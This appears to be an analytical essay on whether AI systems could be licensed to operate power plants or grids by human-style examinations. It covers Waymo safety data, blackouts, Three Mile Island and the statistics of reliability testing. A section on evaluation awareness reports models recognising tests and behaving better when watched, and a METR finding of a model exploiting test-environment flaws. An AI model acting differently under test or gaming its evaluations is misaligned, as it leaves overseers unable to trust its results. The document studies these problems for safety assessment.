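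Austin's school district reported thousands of similar violations around stopped school buses that school year, and officials attributed the vast majority to human drivers, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 by Waymo cars by late January. These counts don't show which kind of driver is safer around school buses, because there are far more human drivers and nobody has reported how many stopped buses each group met.

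### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and disabled many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up and the delays added to congestion.

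The city's account is more severe. SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation planning agency, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some of the cars were blocking one another. Clearing them might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

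It was reasonable for a single car to stop and ask for help. An examiner who tested one car at one dark traffic light would probably have passed it, because an assistant would have been free to answer. The cars failed together because they all relied on the same limited group of people. A small remote team supporting many automated power plants could have the same problem if one storm affected all the plants.

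### Different failures can still be fewer

Someone could accept everything so far and still prefer the machine, because if it causes far fewer injuries than people do, it may not matter much that some of them happen in unusual ways. Waymo has good evidence that its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

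| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The figures include crashes that were another driver's fault.

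The human rates come from police records of passenger vehicle crashes and exclude freeways. Waymo weights these rates toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to the police. It doesn't adjust the other two categories for unreported crashes, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are.

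Waymo's cars crash differently from people. At the human rate, they would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. The reduction was smaller for crashes in which the front of one vehicle hit the rear of another, with 88 instead of an expected 169. These made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected at the human rate. The data don't show how often the Waymo car was in front. But Waymo had fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in every category it lists, so its different pattern of crashes isn't a sign that its cars are more dangerous overall.

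The comparison has several weaknesses. Waymo does the calculation itself, although it uses crash reports that the government publishes and shares the data so that other researchers can check the result. An earlier version covering 56 million miles was peer-reviewed and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In June 2025, the company narrowed the main web page to the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), but results for minor crashes are still available to download.

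Analysts object that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmark also excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars have had some of their most serious problems. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of them drove into the same closed construction zone on 5 November 2026. California banned the cars from its freeways six days later. Similar incidents in the spring had already led to a recall of nearly 3,900 vehicles, and the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

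Crash statistics also omit some kinds of harm. Waymo counts a crash only if something touches its car, so the comparison leaves out the delayed ambulance and the school buses that its cars passed without hitting anyone. And because remote assistants help the cars, the record doesn't show how safe the cars would be entirely on their own.

Despite these criticisms, Waymo's cars probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate. It is less clear that a similar result would justify letting an automated system run a power plant, for two reasons. Waymo's benchmark is the average of all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, whereas an automated system at a reactor would replace a trained and supervised crew. Failures at several plants can also do more damage if they happen at the same time than if they happen at different times.

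In the example of the hundred plants, suppose the machine is five times less likely than a person to mishandle the disturbance, which is roughly Waymo's advantage in injury crashes. Its identical copies would all fail together one time in 500, and the average number of failures would fall from one to 0.2. If the harm from each failure adds up, the machines are five times safer. But if a hundred simultaneous failures do more than five times as much harm as a hundred separate ones, the independent human operators are the better choice. The harm from car crashes mostly adds up, since a crash in Phoenix doesn't make one in Austin any worse. But on a grid, losing enough plants at once can black out places whose own plants are still working.

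### What no driving test showed

A driving test could not have shown how safe Waymo's cars would be. Human drivers have a serious crash about once every five million miles, so an examiner on an hour-long ride would almost certainly see none, even if the car were much less safe than a human driver. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers comes from hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

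A test would probably also have missed the faults. A car tested with a stopped school bus in July 2025 wouldn't yet have had the software that caused the problem. Even a test of whether cars recognise flooded roads, like the one Sivak and Schoettle proposed, could have missed the fault behind another recall. On faster roads, cars with that fault might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. In the incident that led to the recall, the car detected the water and drove on at reduced speed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo restricted where 3,791 vehicles could drive while it worked on a permanent fix.

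Waymo and its regulators learned about these faults because the cars were already on public roads, where most of the mistakes injured nobody. The operator of a reactor or a grid can rely much less on finding faults this way.

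## What happens when operation differs from the test?

Waymo found many of its cars' faults on public roads. A regulator would want to find a reactor controller's faults in a simulator instead, but that works only if the simulator resembles the plant closely enough. Operation can differ from a test in three ways. Conditions may change, as when a sensor fails or two rare faults coincide. Someone may change the system after it passes, or the system may behave differently when nobody is testing it.

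### New conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in operation. In statistical terms, training examples and test questions are samples from a distribution of situations, and a test score estimates how well the system will do on further samples from that distribution. If the situations in operation come from a different distribution, the score may be a poor guide. For example, a grid controller may have trained on many heatwaves and many broken lines, but never on both together with a faulty voltage sensor.

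Two systems with the same test score often don't cope equally well with P′, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a simple example from earlier research of how this can happen. A game-playing program earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. Running right and seeking the coin earn the same score on such levels, so an examiner would have to move the coin to find out which the program had learned, even after thousands of tests with the coin in its usual place.

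D'Amour and colleagues put this more formally. Training searches a large family of possible models for one, *f*, with a low expected error:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

Here X is a situation, Y is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for getting it wrong. The training process is underspecified if it could return many models whose expected errors are about equally low. Which one it returns may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the random numbers used to start training. These models all score about the same on a test drawn from P, but their errors under P′ can be quite different.

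D'Amour and colleagues trained an image-recognition network 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also trained 30 versions of a larger network, varying only the random details of fine-tuning. They tested every network on ordinary photographs, altered copies of them, and a separate set of photographs showing objects in unusual settings. In the table, the figure after ± is the standard deviation between versions of the same network, in percentage points.

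| Images | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Unusual settings | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

On ordinary photographs, the versions of each network scored almost the same. On pixelated ones, the smaller network's versions varied more than 20 times as much, so one might get 17% right and another 22%. Average accuracy fell by much more than these differences, so most of the damage came from the switch to pixelated photographs and not from an unlucky choice of version. A regulator who had only the scores on ordinary photographs would not have seen the fall in accuracy or the variation between versions.

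The regulator also could not have picked out the best versions, because a slightly higher score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict a higher score on altered ones. Doing well on one kind of alteration did not reliably predict doing well on another. This suggests that adding a scenario with a failed pressure sensor to an operator's examination might show how a machine handles that failure without showing much about how it handles a failed valve.

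A second experiment more closely resembles a plant replacing an instrument. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The versions differed more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two versions closely matched each other in how confidence related to accuracy on each of the four familiar cameras, but differed clearly on the new one.

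When underspecification leaves many models that do equally well on the standard test, a developer can look among them for one that also does well under harder conditions, probably without giving up any ordinary performance. This wouldn't help where the training data are misleading. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training data, so retraining on the same photographs would probably produce the same fault.

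These are image models from 2020, and there is less evidence about systems that might run a plant. Hwang and colleagues saw a possible case in Gemma's poor results on the 2015 boiling water paper, but this was only one exam. The language model that moved a simulated reactor's control rods did worse when researchers merely varied the time at which they measured the final power.

Researchers often train power grid controllers by trial and error in Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE. *RL2Grid* (2025), which sets standard tasks for such controllers, explains that the simulator includes heat limits on lines, limits on how fast generators can change their output, and a waiting period before a disconnected line can be reused. The patterns of demand and generation are realistic, but "under ideal conditions". *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology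 Control* (2026) compares controllers in Grid2Op environments by their average reward, how many steps they keep the grid running, and their decision time in milliseconds. These measures are sensible for comparing controllers on the simulated grid, but they can't show how a controller would cope with a real grid whose equipment doesn't behave as the simulator's designers expected.

### The Iberian blackout

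At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. Forty-nine experts from grid operators, regulators and regional coordination centres investigated the blackout and found no single root cause.

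Voltage on a grid has to stay within a set range. It tends to rise when power lines are lightly loaded, and control rooms can lower it by connecting devices called shunt reactors (unrelated to nuclear reactors), which absorb what engineers call reactive power. Generators can absorb reactive power too.

The voltage began to vary noticeably at 10:30. Around noon, power started to oscillate across the grid, and the Spanish and French operators followed their common protocol. This worked, but it also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within its limits. Some shunt reactors had to be disconnected because voltage had dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected.

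At 12:32:57, generators in Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnected. Another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16 in Badajoz, and 928 megawatts a second later in several provinces. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected to protect themselves. By 12:33:19, 22 seconds after the first of these losses, Spain and Portugal were no longer synchronised with the rest of the continent's grid. Automatic systems cut off some customers' supply, which is the standard defence when there is too little generation. This could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, and it tends to raise the voltage by reducing the load on the lines. Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain, according to Meyer-Tien in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*.

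Nobody in a control room could have diagnosed and stopped this in 22 seconds. The operators' real chance was to reconnect shunt reactors in the preceding minutes, before the voltage rose too far. Power Magazine reports that some of these had been disconnected only minutes earlier, and that there wasn't time for the decisions and manual work needed to reconnect them. pv magazine reports from the full investigation that the operators also couldn't see, in real time, how far generators were falling short of the reactive power the system needed. They had to recognise, with incomplete information, that a procedure that had just worked had left the grid more exposed to a different problem.

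Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, denies that it made a mistake. Red Eléctrica (2026) blames the oscillations, generators that disconnected when they shouldn't have, and generators that controlled voltage less than the rules required. Red Eléctrica (2025) pointed out that voltage on its network was within limits when the first generators disconnected. ENTSO-E's panel was not asked to decide who was liable.

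The blackout in some ways supports automation. A machine could have switched the shunt reactors faster than people did, but so could a simple device that responds to voltage. The investigators recommend better dynamic voltage control, which they say is already technically feasible.

Passing a human operator's test is a weaker argument for trusting a machine that learned to run a grid from past records or simulations than for trusting a person. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that a cascade of disconnections with rising voltage had never before led to a blackout on the continental European grid. Historical records would therefore have contained no example. Two controllers that had performed equally well on every previous day could have responded quite differently that day.

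A simulator could have included a voltage collapse, but its designers would have needed to know how the generators would behave. Many generators had protection settings that didn't meet the requirements or didn't suit the grid. Some conventional generators failed to control reactive power as the rules required. A simulator that assumed all generators followed the rules would have made the grid look safer than it was.

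### When should a pass lapse?

While a reactor operator changes little in the month after an examination, a software update can suddenly change how an automated system behaves. For example, a Waymo release in August 2025 introduced the school bus fault. If the regulator tested only the old version, it has no direct evidence about the new one.

Retesting the new version is an obvious precaution, but an unchanged score doesn't show that it behaves the same way. The 50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained were in effect 50 retrainings of one product, with no change to the data or the design. Their scores varied little on ordinary photographs but by several points on pixelated ones. A retrained plant controller could match its old score and still be worse at handling a rare fault.

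Smaller changes also matter, because a language model's behavior depends on its standing instructions, the tools it can use and how much it reasons before answering. A utility might not think it has changed the operator when it edits the instructions to make alarms easier to read or connects the model to a new maintenance database, but the examiner tested only the earlier configuration.

A sensible rule might suspend the pass after any change that could affect a control decision, until the new version had gone through the automated scenarios again. The regulator could require a full examination, with human examiners, if the underlying model changed or the system took on new duties. Cancelling the pass after every change would discourage developers from fixing known faults quickly, because each correction would mean another examination. A rule that covered only changes the developer considered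 significant would be too weak, because developers don't expect the updates they release to cause faults.

Examiners should also compare the old and new versions. They could run both through thousands of simulated situations and review those where their decisions differed, even if both decisions were acceptable under the marking scheme. This is impractical with people, because an operator can't be tested again as they were a year ago.

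People forget what they don't use, so human operators requalify regularly. Requalification helps catch what they have forgotten and keeps them up to date with changes to the plant and its procedures. An unchanged program doesn't forget, so repeating the same scenarios at regular intervals would add little. But it can become out of date as the plant changes, so a new pump or a revised emergency procedure should reopen the question of whether the program is fit to operate.

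All this assumes that the utility knows when its system has changed. If an outside company hosts the model, it might update the model without the utility noticing. A utility that hosts its own model, as Hwang and colleagues had in mind, can at least keep the version it tested.

### When a system can tell that it is being tested

Learner drivers are more careful with an examiner beside them, but the driving test still has some value because they have to know how to drive carefully to pass it. The problem is worse if behaviour during a test has little to do with behaviour afterwards. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and turned the pollution controls up. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model may learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it to.

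Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported on an experimental OpenAI training run designed to improve a model's capabilities. During the run, the rate at which the model mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The run included no safety training, so the increase seems to have been a by-product of making the model more capable.

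Apollo Research and OpenAI also trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. After the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%, but the rate at which it mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. The researchers then added remarks about being tested to the models' reasoning, or removed them, and this changed how often the models acted covertly. The models may therefore have behaved better partly because they suspected a test. OpenAI has since found that reasoning about being tested increased during capabilities training in o3 and newer models.

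A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models directly whether transcripts came from tests or from real use, using 746 transcripts, mostly of chats and coding work. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, and guessing would give 0.5. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

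Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models extremely rarely made visible remarks about testing in its own experiments, but warns that they may be aware without revealing it. It also cites a study in which suppressing such awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes made the model more likely to misbehave. Effects seem to vary with the model and the task, so a regulator couldn't assume that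 a particular machine's test results were either sound or worthless.

A test might be harder to recognise for a plant controller than for a chatbot, because the controller mostly sees instrument readings and a good simulator can produce realistic ones. A test can also use real readings. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) gave language models replayed records from an industrial plant, cut off at the point where the model had to make its judgement. A recording can test whether a model diagnoses a fault correctly, but it can't show what the plant would have done if the model had closed a different valve. The models could only read the records in these tasks, and the researchers tested control of the live plant separately.

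### When the score depends on how examiners treat cheating

A model may also find a way to score well without doing what the test was meant to measure. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. In some tasks, the model exploited flaws in the test environment or used methods that the instructions did not allow. METR detected more of this behavior than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

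| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get a different result even with the same scoring rule.

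An operator's test has a fixed pass mark, so a similar disagreement about scoring could decide whether a machine passed. Suppose a machine cleared a simulated alarm by exploiting an error in the simulator, a trick that would be useless in a real plant. A computer that checked only whether the alarm had cleared would give it full marks. Examiners who watched how the machine worked would be more likely to notice the problem, as instructors did when they failed Hawk despite its perfect record of separation.

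METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. If later models misbehave much less in tests, METR would worry that some had learned to avoid detection instead of behaving better, and it says that ordinary pre-release tests can't rule this out. A regulator would have the same difficulty interpreting a machine's spotless test record. METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report, though METR did not change its conclusions as a result.

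### Three Mile Island

People who have passed all the required tests can fail in new situations too. The best-known example at an American reactor is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve correctly opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut.

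The operators judged how much water was in the reactor's cooling system partly from the level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the system under pressure. As water escaped through the open valve at the top of this tank and steam formed elsewhere in the system, the tank's level rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water that had started automatically. Part of the reactor core was later uncovered, and about half the core melted. The leak continued for more than two hours, until a supervisor who had recently arrived suggested closing a backup valve.

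The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, found that the plant's operator candidates had scored above the national average on the NRC's examinations. It also found that their training simulator could not reproduce a rising pressuriser level together with falling pressure, the combination the crew met in the accident. As with machines, the crew's good results under familiar conditions had not established how they would perform under unfamiliar ones.

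GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, looked at eight investigations of the accident. Most investigators blamed a combination of equipment faults, poor designs, and inadequate procedures and operator training. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known about many of these weaknesses for some time but had not considered most of them important. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, a reactor of the same general design, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but no such instructions reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

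The NRC then changed the training and the examinations. It raised the pass mark on the written examination from 70% to 80% and added questions on heat transfer, fluid flow and thermodynamics, the subjects the crew would have needed to work out why the level was rising. It used simulators much more, and later required them to match the operators' own plants. Utilities put an engineering adviser on each shift and founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve training. They also rewrote emergency procedures so that operators could protect the core by responding to symptoms, such as water too close to boiling, before they knew what had gone wrong.

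These changes weaken the case for giving machines the same test. Much of today's examination exists because an earlier version missed a weakness in people, and only a serious accident revealed how much that weakness mattered. The first examination for machines would probably miss some of their weaknesses too. But the symptom-based procedures might help a machine as much as a person, since they reduce the need to recognise an unfamiliar accident before acting.

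### Do people adapt better?

One argument for human operators is that they recover better than machines, even if they fail in new situations. The two valve accidents give this some support. At Davis-Besse, the operators realized that the valve was open and stopped the leak in about 20 minutes. At Three Mile Island, a newcomer questioned an explanation that the crew had accepted for hours. Neither success depended on having rehearsed that accident.

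This is weak evidence, though. Davis-Besse's reactor was running at only about 9% of full power, which gave its operators more time to correct their mistake. Both crews also made the same initial error after similar training, so people can share errors much as copies of a program do. And accidents are a poor sample of human performance, because investigators study in detail the cases where people made things worse, while an operator who deals with a strange fault before it becomes serious may leave only a note in a log.

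People have a clearer advantage in some kinds of perception. D'Amour and colleagues cite earlier research in which image models failed under changes that people did not find difficult. However, recognising a blurred photograph is very different from diagnosing a reactor, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. The claim that people adapt better in an unfamiliar plant emergency is still largely an assumption.

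A fair experiment would put licensed crews and a machine through the same unfamiliar faults in a full plant simulator. Neither the crews nor the machine's developers would see the scenarios beforehand, and some of the faults would have to contradict what both had learned, as the rising pressuriser level did in 1979. Examiners would record how often each made a wrong diagnosis and how long each took to abandon it. If the machine did better, a regulator would have good reason to trust it in new situations, based on a test that human operators don't currently have to pass.

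## How much testing would show that failures are rare enough?

A machine that handled unfamiliar faults better than licensed crews could still fail too often to run a plant alone. Comparing the two over a few dozen faults would show which was better, but not whether either failed as rarely as once in 10,000 emergencies. An operator's examination has too few questions and scenarios to show that. The number of trials needed depends on how rare failures must be.

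### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails each trial with the same unknown probability, *p*, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. Its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is large, a long run of passes is unlikely. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would have given the run less than a 5% chance. The largest value left is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

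p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure.

| Trials passed without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 simulator scenarios | 63% |
| 15 walkthrough tasks | 18% |
| 50 exam questions | 6% |
| 300 trials | 1% |
| 30,000 trials | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The 3/n shortcut is too rough for 3 or 15 trials, so those figures come from the exact formula. A candidate who passed three out of three simulator scenarios might still fail more than half of all such scenarios.

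Candidates can also pass with some wrong answers. A machine that gets 40 out of 50 questions right meets the NRC's 80% pass mark, but its accuracy over all possible questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

These percentages measure exam performance, not the chance of an accident. A wrong exam answer about a pump harms nobody, and at work a colleague, a written procedure or the automatic protection might catch the same mistake. A regulator needs to know how often the system fails when the plant requires it to act. Engineers call each such occasion a demand.

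The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. It is not the probability that the failure rate is below the limit, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

The 3/n rule also depends on the trials resembling real demands. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that test cases must be statistically representative of what the software will meet in use. Examiners favour the most dangerous accident sequences, so the share of scenarios that a candidate fails doesn't estimate its failure rate at work.

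The trials must also be independent. If an examiner makes 30,000 simulator runs by slightly varying 300 emergencies, they may provide little more evidence than 300 independent runs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates how confident a cautious assessor with some doubt about independence could be in a driverless car's safety monitor. As the failure-free record grew, confidence rose at first but eventually fell. A very long run without failures might mean only that conditions had stayed easy.

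Finally, the system must stay the same throughout, someone must judge every result correctly, and there must be no failures. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a rate of 1 in 10,000 from about 30,000 to about 47,000.

### How rare failures need to be

Failures per hour is a natural measure for a system that controls something continuously. A protection system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so it is measured by its probability of failure on demand. An autonomous operator would do both kinds of work, so a regulator might set a target for each.

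IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety systems that contain programmable electronics. Its approach is to quantify each risk and reduce it until it is acceptable (Ladkin, 2011, *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*). The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a maximum probability of failure for protection that rarely has to act. The last column of the table applies the 3/n rule.

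| Target | Maximum probability of failure on demand | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Protection system of the proposed UK EPR, a later reactor | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

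*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a short review of their earlier paper, gives the two nuclear targets. They found it discouraging that the target had become a hundred times stricter in 20 years without matching progress in showing that a system met it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4 but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

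Under British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s, a plant's safety analysis could not assume that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A designer who needed a lower failure rate had to add separate protection. If the software fails once in 10,000 demands and a separate system fails once in 1,000, both will fail once in 10 million, provided their failures are independent.

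These targets are for protection systems, and nobody expects a human operator to meet them. Whether an automated operator would need to meet them depends on how much protection is in place if it fails.

### Why testing alone falls short

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a computer would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers with one copy could expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they could still expect to wait 114 years.

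Testing would still take too long if programmers fixed each fault they found. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to fix 23 faults to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

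Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing brings diminishing returns. Faults that often cause failures tend to appear first, so the faults that remain rarely cause one. In their data from a command and control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

They also asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should conclude from a period *t₀* without failure. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

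t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the program will run for another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a million more hours, an assessor would have to test for a million hours or already have good reason to think the program was that reliable.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would probably take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths,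 so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars matched the human rate of reported injuries.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove self-driving cars safe before the public used them. Waymo's cars have since driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, but the public was already exposed to any faults during those miles.

The guidance for airliner software that Littlewood and Strigini discuss didn't require such proof. It set no numerical limit on software errors because its writers didn't trust any method of estimating them, and it required good development practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini accept that software developed this way may be extremely reliable, but they object that nobody can know this until it has been used a great deal. The objection is stronger for machine learning because, as Zhao and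 colleagues point out, most established ways of checking software don't work on it.

The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence people can collect about it and what they know about similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that many people who cited their earlier paper had read it as setting a fixed limit.

### Adding evidence from outside the test

An assessor rarely starts with no opinion. Zhao and colleagues developed a cautious way to combine test results with what the assessor already has reason to believe. Suppose that, before testing, the assessor is confident to degree *θ* that developers have met a strict goal, a failure rate no higher than *ε*. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than a looser limit, *p*. The method assumes the worst about everything else: if the developers missed their goal, the failure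 rate is only just above *p*, where tests are least likely to reveal the problem. The number of failure-free trials needed is then approximately

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

The formula includes 19 because 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues set the goal at one-hundredth of the human death rate and the limit at the human death rate. An assessor who began 90% confident would need 69 million miles without a death, while one who began 10% confident would need 476 million. The same formula gives these results for a limit of 1 in 10,000 demands.

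| Initial confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52,000 |
| 50% | 30,000 |
| 90% | 7,500 |

Good evidence from elsewhere can therefore save a lot of testing, but the assessor has to justify the initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety system without machine learning, which engineers can check by conventional methods. A good development record is weaker support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all *n* past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next project still has an 8% chance of failing.

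Passing an operator's test couldn't justify 90% confidence that the failure rate is as low as 1 in a million, though it might raise an assessor's confidence a little.

The same approach can be used to calculate how much further testing an updated version needs, given the old version's record. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further testing. Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs 19 million more miles if the assessor is 99% confident of this, and 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor's 90% confidence applied only to the old version.

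Records also need to show which type of error occurred. A safety monitor can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, but some logs record only that it was wrong. Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor who ignores the difference can be far too optimistic, even while trying to be cautious. In one example, a monitor made one error after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who considered the type of error needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain the lost confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who ignored it. With weaker initial evidence about how often each type of error occurred, no number of correct decisions was enough. A utility should therefore record whether a machine shut a reactor down unnecessarily or failed to shut it down when needed.

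### Why people need so little testing

Testing couldn't show that a human operator fails no more than once in 10,000 scenarios either, because the 30,000 simulator scenarios needed would take about 15 years of full-time work at an hour each. Regulators license people after two or three scenarios because they have other reasons to expect them to operate the system safely.

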